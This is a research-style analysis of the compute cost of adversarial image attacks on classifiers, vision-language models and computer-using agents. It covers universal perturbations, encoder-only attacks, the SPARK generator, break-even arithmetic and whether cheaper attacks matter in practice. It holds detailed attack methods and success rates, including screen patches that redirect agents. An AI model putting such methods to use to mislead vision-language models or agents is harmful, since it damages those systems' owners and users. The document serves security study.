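The choice of target label matters for the same reason. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the label that the network ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. For the label ranked last of 1,000, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. They also tested Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels uploaded pictures. After 300 steps on four surrogates, the service returned the target label for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss and for 7 with cross-entropy. The true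 label disappeared for 51 images with each loss.

The two studies also used different kinds of steps. Zhao and colleagues used momentum and gradient smoothing, and they randomly resized and padded the picture before computing each gradient. The perturbation then had to work on many slightly different versions of the picture, which made it less dependent on details of the surrogate. Of these three techniques, only random resizing and padding produced substantial targeted transfer by itself. Plain PGD computes every gradient without resizing or padding the picture, so later steps are more likely to fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate. Liu and colleagues describe the decline at 40 steps as overfitting.

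*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) provides evidence that many steps are not enough to make a targeted attack transfer to another model. It reports targeted attacks optimised on ResNet-50 with the logit loss and tested on Inception-v3. The plain iterative attack never succeeded more than 0.2% of the time, even with 400 steps. With random resizing, the success rate rose from 0.2% at step 10 to 1.7% at step 200, then fell to 1.5% by step 400.

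That paper's method searches for perturbations that still work after a small, unfavourable change to the image. One variant starts this search only after step 100. By then, the strongest existing attack had reached 5.7%. Over the next 100 steps, it gained 0.2 points without the search and 12.8 points with it. At step 400, the rates were 5.8% without the search and 19.6% with it.

Those later steps take more compute because the search calculates extra gradients within each one. Liu and colleagues compared a version of this method with PGD by counting backward passes. With 40 passes, the method fooled unseen networks 5.4% of the time on average, compared with 8.0% for PGD. With 400 passes it reached 9.7%, so it is worth using only if the attacker has enough compute for the additional passes.

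An attacker with a graphics processor can easily run 300 ordinary steps. Zhao and colleagues did so in about three seconds per image on a Tesla P100, in batches of 20. Other kinds of step take more compute. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) notes that three common transfer methods need at least five forward passes per step, or at least 1,500 over 300 steps. Optimising on four surrogates also requires passes through all four.

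### The cost of a step on a vision-language model

A vision-language model has three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, a projection module converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the reply. If an attack defines its loss on the reply, each step has to run all three parts forwards and then propagate the gradient back through them to the pixels, even though only the image changes.

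Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, avoid this by attacking only the encoder. For a targeted attack, they choose a second picture and minimise the mean squared difference between its embedding and that of the attacked image. If the two embeddings are close enough, the language model should describe the attacked image as if it were the second picture. For an untargeted attack, they move the embedding away from its original value. In their example, a model describes a photograph of a tank as an ambulance.

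They used 50 steps and tested four open models on 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet pictures. The limits of 0.05 and 0.20 below are about 13 and 51 brightness levels, both larger than the 8 levels common in tests of classifiers:

| Model | All parameters | Encoder's share | Targeted success, limit 0.05 | Targeted success, limit 0.20 | Untargeted success, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.7 billion | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
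| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 3 billion | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 7.8 billion | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.1 billion | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

On an NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 GB of memory, attacking Qwen2.5-VL through its encoder took about 100 seconds. Attacking it through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. For Qwen and Granite, the encoder-only attack used 10 to 13 GB of memory, and the full attack used 35 to 38 GB.

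The attack saved about 25 GB of memory, but Qwen's other parts have only about 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 GB at two bytes each. Most of the difference probably comes from the intermediate results that the full attack has to store for its backward pass.

The difference in compute per step doesn't fully explain why one run took more than 12 times as long as the other. The encoder has 18% of the parameters, so if compute were proportional to parameters, a step through the whole model would take about 5.5 times as much. The longer run may have taken more steps, but Zini and colleagues don't report its step count. They also give these times for only one model, so the ratio is just an example.

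Even 100 seconds is surprisingly long for 50 steps. For a picture divided into 1,000 patches, one forward and one backward pass through a 670-million-parameter encoder take roughly 2.7 TFLOPs, which an H100 can do in well under a second. Either the pictures were much larger, or the 100 seconds include other work, such as loading the model and generating captions.

Because many attempts fail, a success takes longer on average than a single attempt. At a limit of 0.05, the targeted attack on Qwen worked for 9.2% of the picture pairs. If every attempt takes 100 seconds, the average time per success is about 18 minutes. At a limit of 0.20, the average falls to under seven minutes.

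Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks because success stayed around 2% at every perturbation limit. But a larger limit should have made the attack easier, so it's equally plausible that the attack was failing for some other reason. They used 50 steps throughout, so their results don't show whether 500 would have done better. It's also unclear how far those steps could change the image, because the text names an attack with signed steps but the pseudocode uses the gradient itself.

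### Hours of compute for a thousand images

Attackers can also use image encoders as surrogates for complete vision-language models that they can't read. VCP-Attack, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, optimises each image on as many as eight encoders. Its developers tested the images on seven open-source vision-language models that had played no part in the optimisation, and compared the results with two earlier attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The hours below are for 1,000 images on a single H100:

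| Attack | Hours per 1,000 images | Seconds per image | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCP-Attack, 4 encoders | 20.3 | 73 | 87.6% |
| VCP-Attack, 6 encoders | 30.7 | 111 | 93.1% |
| M-Attack | 31.8 | 114 | 71.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 40.2 | 145 | 70.9% |
| VCP-Attack, 8 encoders | 57.2 | 206 | 94.2% |

VCP-Attack with eight encoders took 57.2 hours and had a success rate of 94.2%, compared with 31.8 hours and 71.9% for M-Attack. The version with six encoders is a better guide to VCP-Attack's efficiency. It took slightly less time than M-Attack, and its success rate was 21 points higher. Adding the last two encoders increased the time by 86% and the success rate by about one point. Memory use rose from about 28 GB with four encoders to 49 GB with eight.

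VCP-Attack repeatedly works out which directions in the embeddings vary most and compares images only along those. This calculation takes about 29% of the optimisation time but needs no additional pass through the encoders, so a count of passes would miss it.

The success rates of VCP-Attack and the encoder-only attack by Zini and colleagues are not comparable. VCP-Attack counted as successful if a language model judged the caption closer to the target than to the original subject, with the options in both orders. Zini and colleagues required the caption to have the same meaning as the target, which is a stricter test because a vague caption can be closer to "cockatoo" than to the original subject without describing a cockatoo.

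### Step counts for patches on a screen

The largest step counts come from attacks that have to work in many situations. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on computer-using agents, which are vision-language models that read screenshots and operate a computer. Altering a patch of the screen can change what such an agent does. A patch optimised for one user request and one screenshot took up to 600 steps in a desktop background and up to 3,000 in a social media picture. Patches optimised for many combinations of requests and screenshots took up to 20,000 and 28,000 steps respectively. A desktop patch optimised for three models at once took about 74,000 steps.

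A general patch took 33 times as many steps as the narrow desktop patch (20,000 versus 600), but the difference in compute was larger. Each step for the general patch used eight combinations of request and screenshot, so it required 160,000 forward and backward passes in total, about 270 times as many as the 600 steps for the narrow patch.

More optimisation does not necessarily make an image work on other models. According to Aichberger and colleagues, a study by Schaeffer and colleagues, presented at ICLR 2025, found that images optimised on some vision-language models failed on others. VCP-Attack did work on other models, but it only had to change the subject of a caption, in any wording, so far more outputs counted as success than in an attack that needs one exact output.

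## Spreading the cost of an attack over many images

The general desktop patch that Aichberger and colleagues optimised took about 270 times as much compute as their narrow one. It is still the cheaper choice for an attacker who would otherwise need more than 270 narrow patches. An attacker can pay once and reuse the result in three ways:

- A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.
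- A generator network is a second network that outputs a new perturbation in one or a few forward passes. After training, it needs no gradients.
- A learned starting point is a perturbation, usually from a generator, that the attacker then improves with ordinary gradient steps. It saves some of those steps but not all of them.

If the one-off cost is $T$, each later attack costs $c$ and the attacker makes $N$ attacks, the amortised cost of each attack is

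$$\frac{T}{N} + c$$

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) reports times for both kinds of attack on networks that plan a self-driving car's path from camera images. On one RTX 3060 graphics processor, a 20-step PGD attack on a single camera frame took 1 to 2 seconds, and training one patch for use in every scene took 10 to 15 minutes. If the patch takes 12 minutes and each single-frame attack takes 1.5 seconds, using the patch on 100 frames works out to 7.2 seconds per frame. The patch takes less time than attacking each frame separately once it is used on more than 480 frames.

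Whether 12 minutes of training takes more compute than 20 steps per image depends on the number of attacks, $N$, which counts only attacks for which the reusable result is suitable. The patch can have any colours but covers only part of a nearby vehicle, while the 20-step attack changes a whole frame by at most 8 brightness levels, so one can't always replace the other. If two attacks have different success rates, it is fairer to divide the amortised compute of each by its success rate, which gives the compute per success.

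### One perturbation for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built a single perturbation $v$ from a set of training images. Their algorithm runs DeepFool on one image after another:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add $v$ to the next training image. If this already changes the network's label, go on to the following image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to $v$.
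4. If $v$ now exceeds the perturbation limit, project it back to the nearest point within the limit.
5. After a sweep through all the images, measure how many labels $v$ changes. Stop if the share has reached a chosen target, and otherwise start another sweep.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per category, to build a single perturbation, then tested it on the 50,000 validation images. When it could change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels, the perturbation changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the validation images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. The rates on the training images were almost the same, so the perturbation was not overfitted to them.

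Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made several sweeps but don't say how many. As a rough estimate, if DeepFool takes three iterations per image, each with one forward and ten backward passes, a sweep over 10,000 images needs at most 330,000 passes, plus 10,000 to measure the result. 20-step PGD needs the same total to attack 8,500 images. Five sweeps would therefore take at most as many passes as attacking 42,500 images separately, and probably far fewer, because later sweeps skip every image that $v$ already fools. Adding the finished perturbation to an image takes no passes.

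A small set of images is often enough to compute a universal perturbation. One computed from 500 training images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that fooling a network on half of all images takes around 2,000 training images. According to *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Khrulkov and Oseledets later used a different method that needs only 64 images.

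A universal perturbation is larger than one computed for a single image. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the universal perturbations had an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network. They calculate this by multiplying the norm of the smallest perturbation for an individual image by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values in the image. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the smallest individual perturbation has a norm of about 52. The universal perturbation is nearly 40 times as large and still fails on some images.

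One perturbation can work on many images because the shortest perturbations for different images tend to lie in a small set of shared directions. In a test on one network, random perturbations of length 2,000 fooled the network on only 10% of images. A random perturbation of the same length built from the 100 main shared directions fooled it on 38%, and the algorithm's perturbation fooled it on 85%.

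The attacker also can't choose which wrong label an image gets. The perturbation pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, which the algorithm had found by itself. If the target's owner retrains the network, the attacker may have to compute a new perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on images carrying universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for it. The new one still worked on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before the extra training.

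*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) trained two universal perturbations to make vision-language models answer questions about sets of images wrongly. Training went through 17,000 samples, each with several images and a question, 20 times in batches of 128. This took about 2,660 updates but 340,000 forward and backward passes through a vision-language model, for a total of 48 GPU-hours on A100s. With a perturbation limit of 12/255, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on average across seven models and five sets of questions.

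Once the two perturbations were ready, making an attacked example took 0.5 seconds. Ishmam and colleagues compare this with 600 seconds for Jailbreak-MLLM, which optimises each image separately. On those figures, the time saved exceeds the 48 hours of training after about 290 examples. But Jailbreak-MLLM was designed to draw harmful answers from a model, not merely wrong ones, so the comparison mainly shows how soon training saves time overall when the alternative takes ten minutes per image.

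### Perturbations from a generator

Unlike a universal perturbation, a generator can adapt its perturbation to the task, but its speed is of little use if the perturbation is weak. AnyAttack is a generator trained to make a vision-language model describe one picture as if it were another. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a generation time of microseconds per image, but AnyAttack succeeded on only 0.3% to 3% of image pairs across six open models.

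One likely reason is that AnyAttack receives only the target image, not the source image it is supposed to disguise. It therefore produces something close to a universal perturbation for each target.

AnyAttack used little compute per success in a test where it succeeded on only 0.4% of pairs. It takes 0.013 TFLOPs per image, which works out to about 3 TFLOPs per success. PRAFAttack, the 300-step gradient attack that Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, took about 93 in that test. But AnyAttack's successes could fall on any of the pairs. An attacker who needs a particular image to pass for a particular target can't treat 250 attempts with the same generator as 250 independent chances.

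### How SPARK learns a starting point

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called SPARK, whose output can be used as an attack on its own or as the starting point for a gradient-based one. An earlier method also used a generator to start attacks on image classifiers, but it needed the target's gradients. SPARK uses three surrogate encoders instead.

SPARK receives the source image $x$ and a list $z$ containing the target picture's embeddings from the three encoders. It starts from a random perturbation and improves it in four passes through the same small network $G$:

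$$h_{k+1} = h_k + G(x, z, \tanh h_k, k) \qquad\qquad \delta_{k+1} = \epsilon \tanh h_{k+1}$$

Here $k$ counts the passes and $h_k$ holds one unrestricted number for each pixel value. Because $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within its limit without projection. Suppose the limit is 16 levels and a pixel value has a perturbation of 8, which corresponds to $h = 0.55$. If the network adds 0.5 to $h$, the perturbation rises to 12.5 levels. Adding another 0.5 raises it only to 14.6.

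SPARK is trained with the loss that PRAFAttack uses:

$$L = -S_{\text{global}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{summary}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{patch}}$$

The first term rewards similarity between the final embeddings of the attacked image and the target image. The second penalises differences between summaries of the whole image at selected intermediate layers, and the third penalises differences between small squares at matching positions in those layers. Because the two images have different layouts, the third term uses only the 60% of squares that match best. The selected layers are those whose gradients align most closely with the gradient of the final similarity.

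During training, the program computes this loss after each of the four passes and averages the results. The gradient runs back through the encoders to the generator, but only the generator's weights are updated. After training, the attacker needs only forward passes to use SPARK.

On new images from familiar categories, SPARK succeeded 53.4% of the time with four passes, compared with 43.7% for a wider network that used about as much compute in a single pass. Giving each of the four passes its own weights made the generator four times as large and lowered the training loss, but success fell to 50.8%. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the larger version overfitted to the surrogate encoders. In a separate test, running the four-pass generator for up to 24 passes raised success only from 53.2% to at most 54.4%.

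### Fifty steps instead of three hundred

Shahgir and colleagues used SPARK to start three gradient-based attacks, each with a perturbation limit of 16/255: PRAFAttack, MPCAttack and MAttack-v2, a successor to M-Attack. They tested each attack on 1,000 image pairs from the 800 ImageNet categories used in training, 1,000 from 200 other ImageNet categories, and 1,000 from ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs. They counted an attack as successful if a language model scored the similarity between captions of the attacked image and the target at 0.5 or higher.

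The table shows average success rates on six open vision-language models, with 300 gradient steps for each attack except in the last row:

| Attack | Familiar categories: random start | SPARK start | Other categories: random start | SPARK start | ObjectNet: random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 43.0% | 52.0% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 44.7% | 57.8% | 31.6% | 40.9% |
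| MAttack-v2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 49.7% | 64.5% | 30.7% | 45.4% |
| SPARK alone, no gradient steps | – | 53.4% | – | 40.8% | – | 19.9% |

PRAFAttack succeeded on 63.4% of the familiar pairs with 50 steps from a SPARK start, compared with 61.6% with 300 steps from a random start.

Shahgir and colleagues argue that the benefit goes beyond a quicker start, because it was still there after 600 steps. But the gap narrowed from 7.4 points at step 300 to 3.4 points at step 600, when the rates were 70.2% and 66.8%, and it might close in a longer run.

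The larger gains for MPCAttack and MAttack-v2 may also come partly from PRAFAttack's loss. SPARK's output was already more successful on familiar categories than either attack was after 300 steps from a random start. When Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with MPCAttack's loss instead of PRAFAttack's, its success rate on its own fell from 53.4% to 41.6%. One could test this explanation by starting MPCAttack from a short run of PRAFAttack and measuring how much of the gain remained.

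Used on its own, SPARK is much weaker on unfamiliar images. It beat MPCAttack and MAttack-v2 on familiar categories but lost to both on the other categories and on ObjectNet, where its success rate was less than half of PRAFAttack's. It was much more useful on unfamiliar images as a starting point for gradient steps, and PRAFAttack gained even more from it on ObjectNet than on familiar categories. Gradient steps can apparently correct a poor initial guess if it points in a useful direction.

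SPARK also helped a stronger version of PRAFAttack that uses five encoders, without any retraining. On familiar categories, average success on the six open models rose from 72.6% to 76.2%. On three closed models, it rose from 48.8% to 53.2%:

| Closed model | Random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% |

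The success rates depend on which judge scores the captions. When Shahgir and colleagues rescored the open models' captions with a more lenient model, the success rate from a random start rose from 72.6% to 82.4%, and the gain from SPARK shrank from 3.7 to 2.9 points.

SPARK adapts less easily to a change in the perturbation limit. When Shahgir and colleagues scaled down or clipped its perturbations to fit a limit of 8/255, the success rate was at most 5.3%. A new generator trained for that limit reached 22.1% on familiar categories, close to PRAFAttack's 22.5%. On ObjectNet, it reached 8.9%, compared with 19.3% for PRAFAttack. Using the new generator as a starting point raised PRAFAttack's success rate on familiar categories from 22.5% to 25.4%.

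### The same 300 steps at different costs

The three attacks that SPARK starts all take 300 steps, but MAttack-v2 needs far more compute than the other two. With three encoders, it takes 1,366 TFLOPs per image, compared with 57.0 for PRAFAttack and 56.1 for MPCAttack. SPARK's four passes take about 0.37 TFLOPs, including computing the target's embeddings.

A forward or backward pass through the three encoders takes about 0.09 TFLOPs. An ordinary step uses one of each, so 300 steps take about 54 TFLOPs, close to the figures for PRAFAttack and MPCAttack. MAttack-v2 uses ten crops of the source image and three target pictures in every step. If it runs every crop forwards and backwards (20 passes) and computes new embeddings of each target for every crop (30 passes), 300 steps would take 1,350 TFLOPs, which nearly matches the reported total.

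The differences in running time are much smaller. Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on A100 processors at 85 seconds per image for MPCAttack, 109 for PRAFAttack and 140 for MAttack-v2. MAttack-v2 thus took 28% longer than PRAFAttack, although Shahgir and colleagues calculate that it needs 24 times as much compute. A processor can handle ten crops at once, which would explain part of the discrepancy. The two teams may also have used different settings, and Wang and colleagues ran PRAFAttack with five encoders instead of three.

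### When the training pays for itself

Shahgir and colleagues estimate the cost of training from its parts. They count each generator pass three times, because its weights change, and each pass through the frozen encoders twice. With four generator passes at 0.071 TFLOPs each and four evaluations of the loss at 0.090, one training example takes

$$4 \times 3 \times 0.071 + 4 \times 2 \times 0.090 = 1.572 \text{ TFLOPs}$$

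Training used 50,400 image pairs, each about 160 times, for a total of 8.192 million examples. The calculated compute was 12.9 million TFLOPs, and the measured total was 13.1 million.

After training, 50 steps of PRAFAttack take 9.5 TFLOPs and the starting point takes 0.37, for a total of about 9.9. A full run from a random start takes 57.0. Each attack therefore saves about 47.1 TFLOPs, and the break-even point is

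$$N^* = \frac{13{,}100{,}000}{57.0 - 9.9} \approx 278{,}000 \text{ attacks}$$

The amortised cost falls slowly at first:

| Number of attacks | Training cost per attack | Total per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13,100 TFLOPs | 13,110 TFLOPs |
| 100,000 | 131 | 141 |
| 278,000 | 47.1 | 57.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.1 | 23.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.3 | 11.2 |

Training SPARK would take 230 times as much compute as running PRAFAttack in full on 1,000 images. Even over an unlimited number of images, SPARK can't reduce compute by more than a factor of about 5.8, because each image still needs 50 gradient steps.

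The savings offset the training compute after far fewer attacks when each attack uses more compute. PRAFAttack with five encoders takes 893 TFLOPs per image, and Shahgir and colleagues found that 100 steps from a SPARK start gave results comparable to 300 from a random one. Starting from SPARK therefore saves about 595 TFLOPs per attack, which offsets the training compute after about 22,000 attacks. For an attacker who would otherwise use MAttack-v2 on familiar categories, and who is satisfied with SPARK's output alone, the number is about 9,600.

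However, these calculations don't account for SPARK reaching success rates that the random start didn't. Attacks succeeded 69.0% of the time with 300 steps from a SPARK start, compared with 66.8% with 600 steps from a random one. Someone who wants the highest success rate might therefore find the training worthwhile well before the break-even point.

The training compute figure is also incomplete because it covers only one successful run. Shahgir and colleagues trained about a dozen versions of the generator to choose and test its design, and anyone developing a new generator would have to run such experiments too.

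The break-even point could be different if measured in elapsed time instead of operations. Five-encoder PRAFAttack performs 893 TFLOPs in 109 seconds on an A100, or about 8 TFLOPs per second. At that rate, training SPARK would take around 19 days on one A100. It would probably be quicker, because training handles 32 examples at a time and can use the processor more fully than an attack on a single image. Fewer attacks would then be needed to make up for the training time than for the training operations.

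### Using a generator that someone else trained

Shahgir and colleagues have published SPARK's code and weights. For anyone who downloads them, $T$ is zero, so the saving starts with the first image. PRAFAttack with three encoders then takes 9.9 TFLOPs per image instead of 57.0, with about the same success rate.

Publication spreads the compute used for training over everyone's attacks. If 300 people each attack 1,000 images, their combined 300,000 images pass the break-even point of 278,000, which none of them would have reached alone. A published universal perturbation is even easier to share, because the recipient only has to add it to an image, which doesn't require a graphics processor.

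The published generator saves compute only for attacks it suits. Someone who needs a limit of 8/255 has to train a new one unless another team releases it. At that limit, 300 steps from a SPARK start succeeded on 25.4% of familiar pairs, about the same as 600 steps from a random start, which succeeded on 25.0%. The SPARK start therefore saves about 57 TFLOPs per attack, and a new training run of the same size would save as much compute as it used after about 231,000 attacks.

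## Whether fewer steps make attacks more dangerous

An attack that needs 50 steps instead of 300 looks like a greater practical threat. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Fewer steps cost less.
2. Optimising the image makes up a large part of an attacker's total cost.
3. That cost now limits how many attacks people carry out, or how much harm the attacks do.
4. Therefore, fewer steps lead to more attacks or to worse ones.

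The premise that fewer steps take less compute holds if nothing else about the attack changes. It may not hold if each step does more work, or if the attack needs a generator that someone first has to train. Counting operations instead of steps fixes the premise and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. No benchmark can settle whether optimisation uses most of an attacker's resources or whether it holds attackers back, because both depend on the attackers.

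### The price of an attack

Suppose that a rented graphics processor carries out 100 trillion useful operations a second and costs 3 US dollars an hour. Both figures are assumptions, and every price below scales with them. PRAFAttack with three encoders takes 57.0 TFLOPs per image, so it runs for 0.57 seconds and costs about a twentieth of a cent. The table applies the same conversion to other operation counts from Shahgir and colleagues:

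| Attack | TFLOPs per image | Seconds per image | Rent per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.3 cents |
| PRAFAttack, 50 steps from a SPARK start | 9.9 | 0.10 | 8 cents |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 57.0 | 0.57 | 48 cents |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps, five encoders | 893 | 8.9 | 7.44 dollars |
| MAttack-v2, 300 steps | 1,366 | 13.7 | 11.38 dollars |

Taking 50 steps from a SPARK start instead of 300 from a random one saves 39 cents per 1,000 images.

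Real attacks cost more than this, partly because processors run them well below the assumed speed. PRAFAttack took 109 seconds per image with five encoders, 12 times the estimate from the table, which raises the cost to about 9 cents. Many attempts also fail. PRAFAttack succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol on only 16.4% of image pairs from ObjectNet, so each success would cost about 55 cents. That is more than a thousand times the first estimate, but it equals only 66 seconds of pay at 30 dollars an hour.

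Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found that researchers rarely report what an attack costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own work.

They illustrate what this leaves out with a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

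How much the steps matter to the total depends on the number of images. If preparation costs $F$ and optimisation costs $g$ for each of $N$ images, the share that goes to optimisation is

$$\frac{Ng}{F + Ng}$$

Suppose preparation takes 20 hours at $30 an hour, or $600, and optimisation costs 9 cents an image. For 1,000 images, optimisation accounts for $90 of the $690 total, and cutting the steps by two thirds reduces the total by 9%. For 100,000 images, it accounts for $9,000 of $9,600, and the same cut reduces the total by more than 60%. The second premise is therefore false for a small attack but can be true for a very large one, if the human work doesn't grow with the number of images.

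### Costs that fewer steps leave unchanged

An attacker computes the gradient steps on their own hardware and sends the target only the finished image. Taking fewer steps therefore doesn't reduce the number of images the attacker has to submit or the chance that the target's owner will notice the attack.

In a gradient-free attack, each trial is a request to the target, which may cost money, run into a rate limit or attract attention. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says in its guidance on adversarial machine learning that recent gradient-free attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Using fewer queries makes an attack cheaper and harder to notice, so the argument that faster attacks are more dangerous is much stronger for queries than for gradient steps.

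Getting access to a model can also take more effort than attacking it. NIST calls full knowledge of the target a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case. An attacker may have that knowledge if the owner publishes the weights or fails to protect them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) discusses a leak at Clearview AI, a face recognition company, that could have let an attacker download information about its models. Researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email filter first had to train a proxy model. Collecting data for a proxy takes the same work however many steps the attack needs.

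A perturbation for a printed sign must also survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, and the camera's limitations. The optimiser can allow for these by averaging over simulated views, but someone still has to print and photograph the result. If each try takes 20 minutes, ten tries take more than three hours. An image sent over the internet may have to survive compression and resizing instead.

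An image that fools a model may have defeated only one component of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the result depends on several layers and doesn't come back immediately, an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

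Software may remove most of this labour, since surrogate models are free to download and a skilled programmer can write a tool that thousands of others use. Preparation then takes each user almost no work, and the rent becomes a larger share of a very small total cost. Speed also makes such a tool easier to distribute, which is a better reason to worry about fast attacks than the rent they save. A generator that needs a few forward passes might run in a phone app, where a 300-step attack on several encoders would be slow.

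### What attackers have done so far

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, though NIST's account of the study gives 4,600. Most of the pages differed from anything in the training data. According to NIST, the team identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images rather than optimisation.

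These pages are a biased sample because they include only cases where the detector was uncertain. A gradient-based attack run to convergence could have made the detector confidently wrong, and the page would never have reached the researchers. The incident database has a similar gap, since people can report only what they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this limit, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

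Fraudsters also use simple methods against face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Making a deepfake usually requires a neural network and a fair amount of compute, so the need for compute alone didn't deter every attacker.

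More recent evidence adds little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusion, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. An industry survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that evasion attacks occur in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. But evasion also covers cropping and blurring.

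In the cases that *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews, the attacker typically begins by finding a way to query the model without limit, so access seems to be a bigger obstacle than compute.

All this counts against the third premise. If blurring a logo gets a phishing page past the detector, a faster gradient attack gives the phisher nothing new. Attackers may turn to gradients once simple tricks stop working, and the expertise required may be part of what deters them now. But if they haven't adopted an attack that costs a twentieth of a cent, they probably won't adopt one that costs a sixth as much.

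### Where compute does hold attackers back

An attacker who wants a new perturbation for every frame of live video at 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds to compute each one. Bouzidi and colleagues' attack on a driving network took 50 to 100 milliseconds per step on an RTX 3060, so not even one step would fit. On a processor ten times as fast, three to six steps would fit, so an attack that needs five steps might be possible, but one that needs 20 would not. The attacker can avoid this time limit by preparing a reusable patch in advance.

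Small savings per image add up over very large numbers of images. At the assumed speed and rent, running 300 steps of PRAFAttack on 100 million images would cost about $47,500, while running 50 steps from a SPARK start would cost $8,250. If the processor ran 12 times more slowly, as in the five-encoder test, the costs would rise to about $570,000 and $99,000. Few attackers need that many images, but some spammers might.

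Reusable attacks also have a time limit when the target's owner updates the model often. Suppose that a patch takes 12 minutes to train, and that the owner changes the model every 15 minutes and each change makes the old patch useless. The patch then works for 3 minutes in every 15. Halving the training time would triple this to 9 minutes. If the owner changed the model once a day, the same improvement would raise the usable share of the day only from 99.2% to 99.6%.

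Perturbations that must survive many random transformations need more compute in each step. If an attacker averages the gradient over 50 transformed copies of the image, 300 steps take 15,000 forward and backward passes. For three-encoder PRAFAttack, that would be about 2,850 TFLOPs, or 28.5 seconds and 2.4 cents at the assumed rates. This is practical for one poster or sign but not for live video.

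Taking fewer steps doesn't help an attacker who runs out of memory, because a short attack needs as much memory as a long one. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so an attacker with a single processor with 24 GB of memory can't fit the model in it to run even one step. Attacking only the image encoder avoids this problem.

Fewer steps therefore lead to more attacks, or more harmful ones, from attackers who already have access to a suitable model and need results in real time, in huge numbers or before the target changes. For someone who wants to alter a few dozen images and is in no hurry, a higher success rate on the real target matters far more than a shorter run.

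### Whether a defence can rely on expensive attacks

In security engineering, the "work factor" is the amount of work an attacker needs to defeat a protection. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as a principle for comparing that work with the attacker's resources. For example, there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A person typing one every ten seconds needs up to 53 days to try them all, but a program that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Each extra letter multiplies the attacker's work by 26 and adds one keystroke for the user.

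Defences against adversarial images rarely give the defender such a favourable ratio. If a defence forced an attacker to run three-encoder PRAFAttack for 15,000 steps instead of 300, the cost would rise 50-fold, but only to 2.4 cents.

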